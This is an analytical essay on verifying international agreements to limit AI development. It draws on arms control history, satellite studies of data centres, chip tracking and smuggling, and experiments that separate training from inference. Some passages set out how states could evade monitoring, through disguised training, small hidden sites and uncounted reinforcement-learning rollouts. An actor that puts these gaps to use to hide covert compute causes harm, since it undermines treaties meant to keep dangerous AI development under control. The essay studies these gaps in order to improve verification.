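They rated 12 of the excluded technologies as an illustration. Ten landed in the dead zone, including semiconductors and high-performance computers. No treaty limits any of the ten, so including them would have made the theory look stronger. They left the technologies out partly because states gain little from limiting them together and may all benefit from competing over them. Nobody wants a treaty on electricity, for example, so the lack of one does not show that it would be hard to verify.

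Vaynman and Volpe carefully chose to exclude technologies that only enable others, but this weakens their forecast about AI. They conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges", because military AI will look like civilian AI and both will be in use almost everywhere. They also call AI an "enabling technology for numerous other capabilities".

The forecast therefore relies more on the theory's reasoning than on its cases. That reasoning may well apply, since a government that needed to examine another's military software to check a treaty would be asking for some of its most sensitive secrets. But the excluded technologies are not evidence of what would happen if governments badly wanted a limit, because they were excluded partly for lack of such demand.

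Nuclear technology comes closest to being an exception. Its rating mainly covers the capacity to make bomb material, which is a means of production, and states did agree to inspect it. But that capacity has few uses, whereas computer chips have many.

The forecast is also about distinguishing military AI from civilian AI. A limit on all AI systems above a certain size would not depend on that distinction, though it would restrict civilian systems too.

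### Political explanations

Many scholars think that rivals accept limits only when they are roughly equal, because a limit would otherwise lock in one side's lead. China gives this reason for staying out of nuclear talks. Vaynman and Volpe accept that equality may be necessary but doubt that it is enough. If China caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, the two could verify a limit fairly easily, but if it caught up in cyber weapons or spacecraft, they would still struggle to verify one. They suggest that politics may matter most where the technology itself causes few problems, though their study does not test this.

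A country that is ahead may accept or refuse a limit for reasons other than legibility. *Controlling Tomorrow* argues that restricting a technology before it matures appeals only to states that expect to lose their lead soon. Unequal power may also explain part of the dead zone. After Russian and American military delegations discussed a ban on cyber weapons in 1996, Russia repeatedly proposed disarmament treaties for cyberspace at the United Nations, and the United States consistently opposed them. The United States may have doubted that it could verify a ban, or it may have thought it had more to lose from one.

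Another explanation is that states sign when they share an interest in a limit. Some shared interest is clearly necessary, but inferring it from the fact that states signed is circular. Good relations can't be used to measure it either. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia reached agreements in the tense 1980s as well as in calm periods such as 1972 and 2002. Nor did cheating prevent new deals. The two sides negotiated the 1987 missile treaty while Moscow was still violating the 1972 treaty on missile defences with a large radar at Krasnoyarsk.

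Egel and Vaynman add that politics can change how much secrecy a government thinks it needs. Early in the Cold War, Soviet leaders feared that openness would weaken the system's authority at home as well as expose their forces, but this worry had eased by the mid-1980s.

Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, which links agreements to upheaval in a rival's domestic politics, describes two ways in which the resulting uncertainty can lead to one:

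- *Hedging* starts from trust. Two states have been restraining themselves informally, and one begins to doubt the other. They write the arrangement down and add light monitoring, such as exchanges of information.
- *Risking* starts from distrust. A state that was sure its rival would cheat begins to think it might not. An agreement becomes worth trying, but only with close monitoring.

A rough calculation shows how this could work. The value of signing is

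(1 − *q*)*B* − *qL* − *c*.

Here *q* is the chance that the rival intends to cheat, *B* is the gain if it complies, *L* is the loss if it cheats, and *c* is the burden of monitoring, including what inspectors learn. Suppose *B* is 10 and *L* is 12 without monitoring. With close monitoring, *L* falls to 4 and *c* is 1.

| Chance that the rival means to cheat | Value without monitoring | Value with close monitoring |
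|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| 0.6 | −3.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | −9.8 | −3.6 |

A government that lowers its estimate of the chance of cheating from 0.9 to 0.6 still thinks its rival will probably cheat, but a closely monitored agreement is now worth signing. If inspectors would see more, and monitoring cost 3 instead of 1, the agreement's value would again be negative (−1.4). Domestic upheaval and legibility are therefore largely compatible explanations, because upheaval can make a government willing to take a risk and legibility affects how big that risk is.

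Vaynman documents American doubts about the new Soviet leaders in September 1987, when verification topped the list of unresolved issues in the missile treaty. The evidence of Soviet doubts about the United States is weaker. Gorbachev's advisers had noted Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal over secret American arms sales to Iran, but Vaynman has to infer that this made Soviet leaders wonder whether American policy would change. Arms control is also rare even though political upheaval is common, so upheaval can only be part of the explanation.

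### The end of New START

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored the verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, based on factors such as how many methods each used and how much access inspectors had. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, scored 56.84, second only to its predecessor, START. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82.

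Wan and colleagues found that more dangerous weapons tended to have stronger verification, but that politics explained the exceptions better than danger did. They attribute the high verification scores of the American–Soviet treaties to two equal powers that could each demand rigorous checks. But those treaties also dealt with missiles, which are unusually easy to count. Because the scores don't measure legibility, we can't tell from them whether equal power or legibility mattered more.

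New START had strong verification, but President Vladimir Putin still suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 and demanded that the United States end its support for Ukraine. Both sides stopped exchanging data. American officials still judged from their own sensors that Russia did not go far above the limits. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, they thought Russia was probably close to the cap of 1,550 deployed warheads in 2024 and might have exceeded it slightly.

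The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but apparently never replied formally. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Hours later Trump called for a new treaty instead of an extension of the old limits (Sasipornkarn, 2026, *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*). The following week Russia said it would respect the limits as long as the United States did (Wolf, 2026, *Russia agrees to abide by expired New START nuclear arms limits*).

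The reasons governments gave were mostly political. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's head of arms control, said a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", RFE/RL (2026) reported. He meant that it left out China, which declined to join talks because its arsenal was much smaller. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, names Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear buildup as key obstacles to extending the limits.

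The missiles had not become harder to see. Federation of American Scientists researchers think satellites could verify the number of missile launchers on each side, including mobile ones, and keep track of heavy bombers. So the two countries could have agreed to another freeze on launchers like the one in 1972, and they would have had much better satellites to check it.

Warheads are harder to monitor without inspectors. The Federation estimates that the United States could increase the warheads on its land-based missiles from 400 to as many as 800, and that Russia could add about 400 to its own. According to Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned senators that Russia could get ahead in a race to add warheads if Washington ignored Putin's offer.

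Some members of Congress argued in 2023 that Russia could not be trusted and that agreements were useless if nobody could enforce them. Verification was therefore part of the dispute, but it does not explain why the two sides failed to limit even the launchers they could count.

### Agreements on things nobody can check

New START shows that legibility is not sufficient for an agreement. It is not strictly necessary either, because states that thought they had little to lose have signed agreements they could not check, such as the Moscow Treaty of 2002 and the Biological Weapons Convention.

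A victor can also impose a limit on something hard to recognise. After the First World War, the Allies banned most arms production in Germany, where many of some 7,000 factories could make both military and civilian goods. Inspectors could not tell from the machines alone what a factory was for, so they made repeated surprise visits. One company, Rheinmetall, made artillery under the guise of railway work, according to the historian Richard Shuster, whom Vaynman and Volpe cite.

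Legibility may still be necessary where a state wants the weapon and is free to refuse inspectors. No treaty has clearly restrained such a state when others had no way to check its compliance. But such a case would be hard for researchers to recognise. If the Soviet Union had complied with the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, outsiders would have had no good way to confirm it.

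## How visible AI training is

A biological weapons programme can fit in a few rooms, but the largest AI training runs need tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. The chips come from a short supply chain, sit in very large buildings and can use as much electricity as a small city. A government checking compliance with a limit on training could look for evidence in the supply chain, the buildings and the electricity use.

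### The supply chain

Making AI chips requires lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which the most advanced chips require. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all the most advanced processors. It also dominates the packaging step that joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply that memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that having so few suppliers makes it feasible to monitor, or even halt, the production of AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of relevant plants at fewer than 20.

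The ratings below are rough judgements about each link in the chain.

| Link | Observability | Distinctiveness | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | Medium: indoors, but large and few | Low: they also make phone chips | One for extreme ultraviolet |
| Chip plants | High | Low from outside, higher with access | Fewer than 20 plants |
| AI chips | Low: small and easy to move | High on close inspection | A few designers, mainly Nvidia |
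| Data centres | High for large sites, low for small ones | Medium | Many |
| Power and cooling | High for large sites | Low on their own | Many |

The parts of the AI supply chain that are easiest to see from above have the most suppliers. A satellite can photograph a data centre and its power lines, but hundreds of firms can build those. Only ASML can build the best lithography machines, which are housed inside factories that also make phone processors.

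China's experience suggests that chipmaking machines are a bottleneck. The United States and its allies keep the most advanced ones out of China, so Huawei is limited to older manufacturing processes, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Huawei's tightest constraint in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia has 73 times as much of it and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. But a country that cannot make chips may still be able to buy them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

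### From chips to megawatts

Scher and Thiergart estimated that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about 130 megawatts. That is 1.3 kilowatts per chip, although the chip itself uses only 0.7. Most of the difference goes to the rest of the server. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or just under 1.3 per chip.

Newer chips use more power. Colossus 2, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, has a cluster of 110,000 GB300 processors with 220 MW of "compute power", according to a company filing cited in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Epoch AI takes this to mean the power for the servers, which works out at 2 kW per chip, so 100,000 chips would need 200 MW.

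Epoch AI's estimates for the site imply that storage, networking and other computing equipment add about 14 per cent to the servers' load. Cooling and electrical losses then multiply the total by around 1.3, a typical ratio in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers at Colossus 2 in September 2025 and judged that they could support 200 MW, or about 1.65 MW each. The table applies the same ratios to both chips.

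| | 100,000 H100s | 100,000 GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 130 MW | 200 MW |
| All computing equipment | 150 MW | 230 MW |
| Whole site | 190 MW | 300 MW |
| Chillers of the Colossus 2 type | 90 | 140 |
| Floor area | 30,000–150,000 m² | 46,000–230,000 m² |

The floor area is much less certain than the power. Koopmanschap and Barten think a 10 MW site could fit in about 2,000 square metres, while a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, will occupy 100,000 square metres. At those ratios, the GB300 site would cover between six and 32 football pitches. Analysts therefore usually estimate a site's computing capacity by counting its cooling units instead of measuring its roof.

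A 300 MW site uses as much electricity as roughly 300,000 American homes. That is almost 10,000 times the 31 kilowatts that a modern centrifuge plant would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb in a year.

### What satellite studies have found

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) compared company statements with images of the Ajman site and of Colossus, an older data centre in Memphis built by Elon Musk's xAI. Some of the ordinary daylight images it used were free and showed only objects about ten metres across or larger, while others were sharp enough to show the fans on cooling units. The analyst looked for a large building with a flat roof, then for substations, gas turbines, backup generators and cooling equipment around it. A similar building surrounded only by lorries and loading bays is probably a warehouse.

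Khazna, the company building the Ajman site, announced on 15 October 2024 that work had begun, and an image from the previous day confirmed it. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete. But an image taken less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel did not seem close to complete until August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved the end of the first phase to December 2026, which fitted the images better.

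At Colossus, the analyst estimated a capacity of 200 to 500 MW from the cooling equipment, against a published figure of 300 MW. The analyst also estimated that a new substation could supply about 150 MW, based on its size, which matched the local utility's announcement. In April 2025, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at the site, although the permits on offer covered only 15. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

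Satellite images from January 2026 showed only about 350 MW of cooling at xAI's Colossus 2, a site said to have reached 1,000 MW (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*). By June, Epoch AI estimated that the site had 946 MW for computing equipment alone, so the 1,000 MW claim had been several months early.

The companies at Ajman and Colossus 2 had announced more than they had built. A state breaking a treaty would want to appear to have built less than it had, and it would not publish the site's address. These studies therefore show that inspectors can use images to check claims about a known site, which is easier than finding an unknown one. According to the Federation's study, daylight images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch.

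### Comparing Horinger with Colossus 2

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a harder case because the company has disclosed less about it. In a report for Epoch AI, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that the campus has 81,000 *H100-equivalents* of working AI chips, meaning that the chips' combined peak speed matches that of 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's total of about 1.1 million.

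The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. The roofs in the northern zone have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the buildings there probably do not hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other zones have dense cooling, enough for 286 MW of computing equipment. Like the visible differences between bombers in SALT II, the number of cooling towers reflects what a building can do.

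Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were running. In one image, water vapour appeared to be rising from a cooling tower. In another, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when something moves while the satellite takes the picture. Three of the four buildings seemed to be operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) assumes that about 76 per cent of the racks are in use, the rate reported for the local area, and so estimates 170 MW for those three.

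No image showed the chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred how many there were from Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into service about four months after Huawei sells them. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model.

The 90 per cent confidence interval for Horinger's computing power runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even if the figure for Colossus 2 were exact, Horinger could have anywhere from 3 to 13 per cent of its computing power. Much of this uncertainty comes from the cooling model. Epoch AI's researchers told TechSpot that estimates of a site's capacity can be wrong by a factor of two depending on how fast the fans turn. It seems safe to conclude that Horinger is far smaller, but a treaty capping each side at 100,000 H100-equivalents would need a better measurement.

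The Colossus 2 estimate is also firmer because SpaceX published the number of chips in its filing. Epoch AI calculated about 850 MW from the cooling equipment, which is consistent with the figure of at least 830 MW from the filing.

### What an image cannot show

Even a perfect measurement of a site's power would leave its computing capacity uncertain. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment, and Colossus 2 has about 1,180 because its Nvidia chips are more efficient. An analyst who knew that Horinger used 170 MW but wrongly assumed it had Nvidia's latest chips would have estimated 200,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000.

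An image also cannot show what the chips are computing. The same hall can train a new model, run a finished one or simulate the weather. It may also have several tenants. SpaceX, Anthropic and the software company Cursor all use Colossus 2, and Epoch AI knows this because the companies announced it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that elsewhere "we may still be in the dark about who uses it". An inspector inside the building could identify the chips, but would need the operator's records or monitoring devices to learn what they were doing.

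### Compute as a proxy, and chips as its material

What governments worry about is what an AI model can do, such as help someone build a weapon. Nobody can photograph an ability, so most proposed treaties would limit the compute used in training instead:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds.

A cluster of 100,000 GB300s has the computing power of about 250,000 H100s. If it ran at 30 per cent of its peak speed for 90 days, it would perform about 10²⁷ operations. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would forbid training runs above a fixed number of operations, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷.

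Compute is a reasonable proxy because training with more of it has generally made models more capable. Scher and Thiergart still call it highly imperfect, since danger can also come from later adjustments to a model or from how people use it. Better training methods also reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so a fixed limit would gradually allow more capable models, much as SALT I's limit on launchers allowed more warheads.

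In this scheme, AI chips are the closest equivalent of enriched uranium and plutonium. Developers need large numbers of them to train a leading model and can get them from only a few makers. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips ahead of data centres. They point out that AI accounted for less than a fifth of the power used by data centres when they wrote, so inspectors who checked every large data centre would mostly visit buildings unrelated to AI.

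The comparison is weakest on numbers. By mid-2026 the world had about 20.2 million leading AI chips. If inspectors lost track of 1 per cent of them, about 200,000 chips would be unaccounted for, as many as Colossus had in 2025. Plutonium in a processing plant can be measured only with some error. Chips are easier to count because each one is a separate object with a serial number, but inspectors have to know where the chips are.

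Civilian demand for AI chips is also much broader than for enriched uranium. Enriched uranium goes mainly to power stations and a few research reactors, so an order from a bank would attract attention. Banks, hospitals, universities and film studios all have ordinary reasons to use AI chips. Vaynman and Volpe placed semiconductors in their "dead zone", where close inspection reveals too much. A chip register that covered every buyer would reveal much about a country's economy and armed forces.

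Chips also give off no radiation, and they leave no residue like the uranium particles that inspectors found in Iran. But chips go out of date, which helps verifiers. Plutonium separated in the 1960s could still be used in a bomb, while nobody would choose to train a leading model on chips from 2016.

### How well anyone tracks the chips

American export controls offer a partial test. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have evaded the rules on a large scale. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips entered China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If most of those 140,000 chips were about as powerful as an H100, they would provide more computing power than Epoch AI believes Huawei has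 running at Horinger.

The width of that range is as informative as the middle figure. The US government and Nvidia knew how many chips Nvidia had sold, yet outside researchers could not estimate within a factor of ten how many had ended up in the wrong country. Court cases reveal only part of the trade. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, or about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each.

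The smuggling record is a harsh test of whether chips can be controlled, because export controls mainly check the buyer at the time of sale. States report their nuclear material, but nobody has had to report where each chip goes after it is sold. A treaty could require a register that tracked every chip from the factory to a known building, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work for new chips because so few plants make them. The smuggling record suggests that chips sold before the register began would be the bigger problem.

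Researchers have tried to reconstruct that missing register from public information. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify many of the others, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Most of these are probably in ordinary commercial use, since their owners have no duty to report them. But a million chips would be enough for a site on the scale of Colossus 2.

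AI chips can have a known owner but an unknown location. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that hold about 15 per cent of the chips, though it looked only for the largest sites. It also publishes a database of chip imports based on customs and production data, described in its *Geopolitics of AI* (2026). Such data can show an unusual surge of chips into a country but will miss undeclared or misdeclared shipments.

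Even legal chip sales leave large gaps in what Washington knows. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses computing power without something like a rule that makes sellers identify their customers. Data-centre operators could supply some of this information. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48 per cent of them, weighted by investment. Information from these companies would help Washington track chips in friendly countries more than in China.

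### Finding a site nobody has declared

Verifying a treaty on AI training would require checking declared data centres and establishing that no large undeclared ones exist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate tasks and, for undeclared sites, proposes relying mainly on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies, with satellite images as a supplement. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also suggests monitoring electricity use, customs records and large payments. Evidence from one source can show where to look with the others.

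Large sites are easy to see. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents typically has its own substation, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and the biggest need transmission lines that are visible even in publicly available images. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide them. Below that size, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. They think outsiders could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state were trying to hide it.

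The 10 MW figure rests on a single test of image-recognition software by the researcher Joshua Clymer. The software found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed four, all below 4 MW. Intelligence agencies with better images may do better. But *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), which tested how well AI models recognise different kinds of infrastructure from space, found that they did poorly on data centres. When trained on all the data, the models scored between 0.33 and 0.51 out of 1 on a measure that falls when a model misses a data centre or mistakes something else for one. A baseline that used random features scored 0.29.

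False alarms matter because ordinary buildings far outnumber secret data centres. Suppose a country has ten undeclared sites among 50,000 large industrial buildings, and the software finds all ten but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would produce about 510 alarms, only ten of them real. Analysts would have to narrow these down with other evidence before asking for an inspection. Thermal images could help, since nearly all the electricity a data centre uses ends up as heat. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can take thermal images that show objects about 3.5 metres across.

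Large data centres are few enough to inspect. A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten put the number above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, though it probably missed some in China. The International Atomic Energy Agency already checks more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. The same estimate put the number of data centres above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000, far more than any existing inspectorate could visit regularly.

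Whether it is enough for satellites to detect sites of 10 MW depends on where a treaty sets its limit on training. At 30 per cent of peak speed, a site with 10,000 H100s would need more than five years to perform 10²⁷ operations, so a state that wanted to exceed a limit that high in a reasonable time would need a much larger site or several sites working together. The same 10,000 chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 19 days, and 1,000 chips could do so in just over six months. A site with 1,000 chips would need only one or two megawatts, well below the size that satellites can reliably detect.

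## The low visibility of inference and model weights

A data centre can train a new model one week and run a finished one the next, and its roof and cooling towers will look the same. Most proposed treaties would limit only training, so inspectors would have to tell the two activities apart. A treaty could also try to limit inference or the possession of certain models, but this would be harder to check because a finished model is only a file.

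### What the chips do

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each token, chips run the preceding text through the model's weights, a calculation called a *forward pass*. Inference consists of forward passes and leaves the weights unchanged.

Training adds two steps. In the *backward pass*, the chips work out how each weight should change to reduce the model's errors. In the *weight update*, they make those changes. The backward pass takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass, so training on a text takes about three times as much as running the model on it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that an operator can spread the extra work over time but cannot skip it, because without it the model would learn nothing.

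These steps leave several traces.

| Trace | Training | Inference | How a verifier could measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic between chips | Heavy, often among thousands of chips | Mostly within small groups | Network taps |
| Memory | Weights, proposed changes and intermediate results | Weights and notes on each conversation | Counters built into the chips |
| Traffic in and out | Little while a run is under way | A steady flow of requests and answers | Network taps |
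| Power over time | Rises and falls about once a second | Irregular | Sensors on the chips' cables or the site's supply |

The chips in a large training run each process part of the data, then combine their proposed changes to the model's weights before the next round. For a model with a trillion weights, the changes from one round can total a terabyte or more, while a 1,000-word answer takes up about six kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could use this difference by limiting groups of about 128 chips to slow outside connections. Each group could still answer users but could not efficiently join a large training run.

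During training, power use rises and falls in a cycle because all the chips calculate at once, then draw less power while they exchange results. Inference doesn't produce this cycle because users' requests start and finish at different times.

None of these traces shows up in a satellite image. The operator's software normally reads the counters on the chips, so a state could report false figures unless the chips had tamper-resistant features. Inspectors could own the taps and power sensors, but the inspected state would have to let them install the devices. Whistleblowers and staff interviews, which Baker and colleagues would use to find hidden sites, could also reveal what a known cluster is for.

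### Experiments on telling them apart

Researchers published several tests of this kind between June and November 2026. Rahman and Tajdari took nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second. They recorded about 1,400 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop chip to the latest data-centre chips. Their software correctly identified whether a chip was training a model in 98.2 per cent of cases, and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other work as training. It did almost as well or better on each type of chip when they left that type out of its training data.

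They also tried to fool the software. It detected only 43 to 87 per cent of the hardest disguises, which they had designed knowing how an earlier version worked. All these results depend on the readings being genuine.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that assumption by clamping their own sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were new to it. The weight update was the clearest sign of training, because the chip mostly waits for memory during the update, so its power draw briefly dips.

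Disguising the training cut its speed by 28 to 69 per cent. The software detected the most difficult disguise 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98 per cent of the time after Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule to detect the dip. They wrote the rule with that disguise in mind, so the higher figure is a less reliable guide to how well the software would detect a new disguise.

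Inspectors could instead record the pattern of current a chip draws during its declared work and treat any other pattern as suspicious. Kimpson (2026) tested this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The system caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could probably ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run should trigger them on many chips at once.

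The method depends on an honest first recording. When Kimpson left out idle time, the system raised an alarm almost constantly while the chip was idle, so inspectors would have noticed the mistake. But when the first recording included training, the system could miss later training without any sign of a problem. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem if a state's opening declaration is false.

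A meter on the site's power supply would be much simpler than a sensor on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the once-a-second cycle in simulated readings. Set to give a false alarm in 1 per cent of five-minute periods, or about three a day, their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data. With a stricter setting and a full day of readings, the best disguise they found escaped detection 13 per cent of the time. In small-scale tests, that disguise required roughly two to four times as much compute to train equally well.

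The simulation has not been checked against readings from a real data centre. The meter also detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, and other equipment can produce a similar cycle. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) instead uses power readings to set an upper bound on how much hidden computation of any type could have taken place.

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected that it would be difficult to classify workloads from measures such as power use if a state was trying to hide them. The experiments are more encouraging, and Rahman and Tajdari found disguised training easier to detect when several chips worked together. But their largest machines had eight chips, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights. Nobody has published a test on a cluster large enough to matter to a treaty, with a state's engineers trying to defeat the detection.

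### Why the boundary is blurring

The training in these experiments was mostly the traditional kind, in which a model learns from a fixed dataset. Developers now also rely on *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks, such as writing a program, and software scores the attempts. The chips then adjust the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Researchers call the attempts *rollouts*, and producing them is inference.

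Rollouts take up most of the time in reinforcement learning. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that they accounted for 84 per cent of the time for a coding model and 91 per cent for a mathematics model, and for more than 95 per cent when the models could write longer answers. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that rollouts could use 70 per cent of the computing resources. *Selective Rollout* (2026) gives a share of about 95 per cent for a model trained on multi-step tasks. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the share depends heavily on the length of the answers.

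A treaty that limits training therefore has to say whether rollouts count. If it counts only the chip time spent on updating the weights, the real total is

total chip time = counted chip time ÷ (1 − share spent on rollouts).

With a share of 70 per cent, a developer could use 3.3 times as much chip time as the limit appears to allow. With 95 per cent, it could use 20 times as much.

If rollouts do count, inspectors have to distinguish them from ordinary service to customers. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes generating a large model's rollouts with vLLM, a program that companies also use to serve customers. The speed of the chips' memory usually limits both kinds of work. The once-a-second power cycle would also be missing for long stretches. *SortedRL* puts a single round of rollouts at 15 to 20 minutes for a model with 32 billion weights.

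Generating rollouts should still differ from serving customers in one way, because the chips that generate rollouts need the updated weights after each round, whereas a company has no reason to replace the model its customers use several times an hour. A network tap might detect these large, regular transfers, though none of the experiments above tested this.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in October 2026, shows how much developers can gain from later training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the earlier Kimi K3 with substantially more compute spent on later training, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of subject areas. The score on the company's own test of long coding tasks rose from 55.95 to 61.2 per cent. A limit that covered only the first stage of training would have applied equally to both models.

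More inference can also improve the results of a model whose weights never change. Suppose that a model solves a problem in 5 per cent of its attempts and that a program can recognise a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 per cent.

The gain is smaller if nobody can check the answers, or if the model keeps failing for the same reason. Models can also use more inference to reason longer before they answer.

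*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference "may cease to be a reliable governance boundary", and that nobody has worked out a full framework for governing inference. A limit on training would still make it harder to build a larger model from scratch, but a state could comply with it while its existing models became more capable.

Extending the limit to inference would make inspections more intrusive. Training data and methods are mostly trade secrets, but records of inference can include a company's plans, a patient's symptoms or an intelligence agency's questions. Inspectors could avoid reading these records by measuring only power and traffic, but then they could not tell what the model was being asked to do.

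### Many copies and one copy

Large-scale inference still needs data centres. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only about 104 billion of them for each token, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Each weight used takes about two operations, so each token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations. Running a million tasks at once, at 50 tokens a second each, would take about 10¹⁹ operations a second.

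A GB300 chip has a peak speed of about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If each chip ran at a tenth of that speed, the work would need about 21,000 chips. With cooling, they would use about 60 megawatts, six times as much as the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect when nobody is hiding it.

Running a single copy takes far less. AMD (2026) ran Kimi K3, which has about as many weights, on one machine with eight of its chips. Each token passes through only a few of the model's parts, but the chips have to hold every part in memory because the next token may need different ones. That takes about 205 gigabytes per chip. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends the same number of chips, from either Nvidia or AMD.

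An eight-chip machine would use about 24 kilowatts at the Colossus 2 ratio of 3 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. That is less than the 31 kilowatts used by a modern centrifuge plant that makes material for one bomb a year. A 10-megawatt site could hold about 400 of these machines, so a satellite could not pick out a single one in an ordinary office building. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for a commercial service, according to the cloud company Northflank, but 64 chips would still need only about 0.2 megawatts.

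Smaller models need even less hardware. Google's Gemma 4 26B compresses to about 14 gigabytes and fits on a single 16-gigabyte graphics card, according to GMI Cloud's *which gpu clouds support kimi k2 and the latest open source llms*. It is much less capable than the largest models, though smaller models keep improving.

Whether a treaty can rely on monitoring data centres depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. A state that wanted AI to do the work of a million researchers or run thousands of hacking campaigns at once would need a large site, but someone who wanted expert advice on making a weapon might need only one copy of a model.

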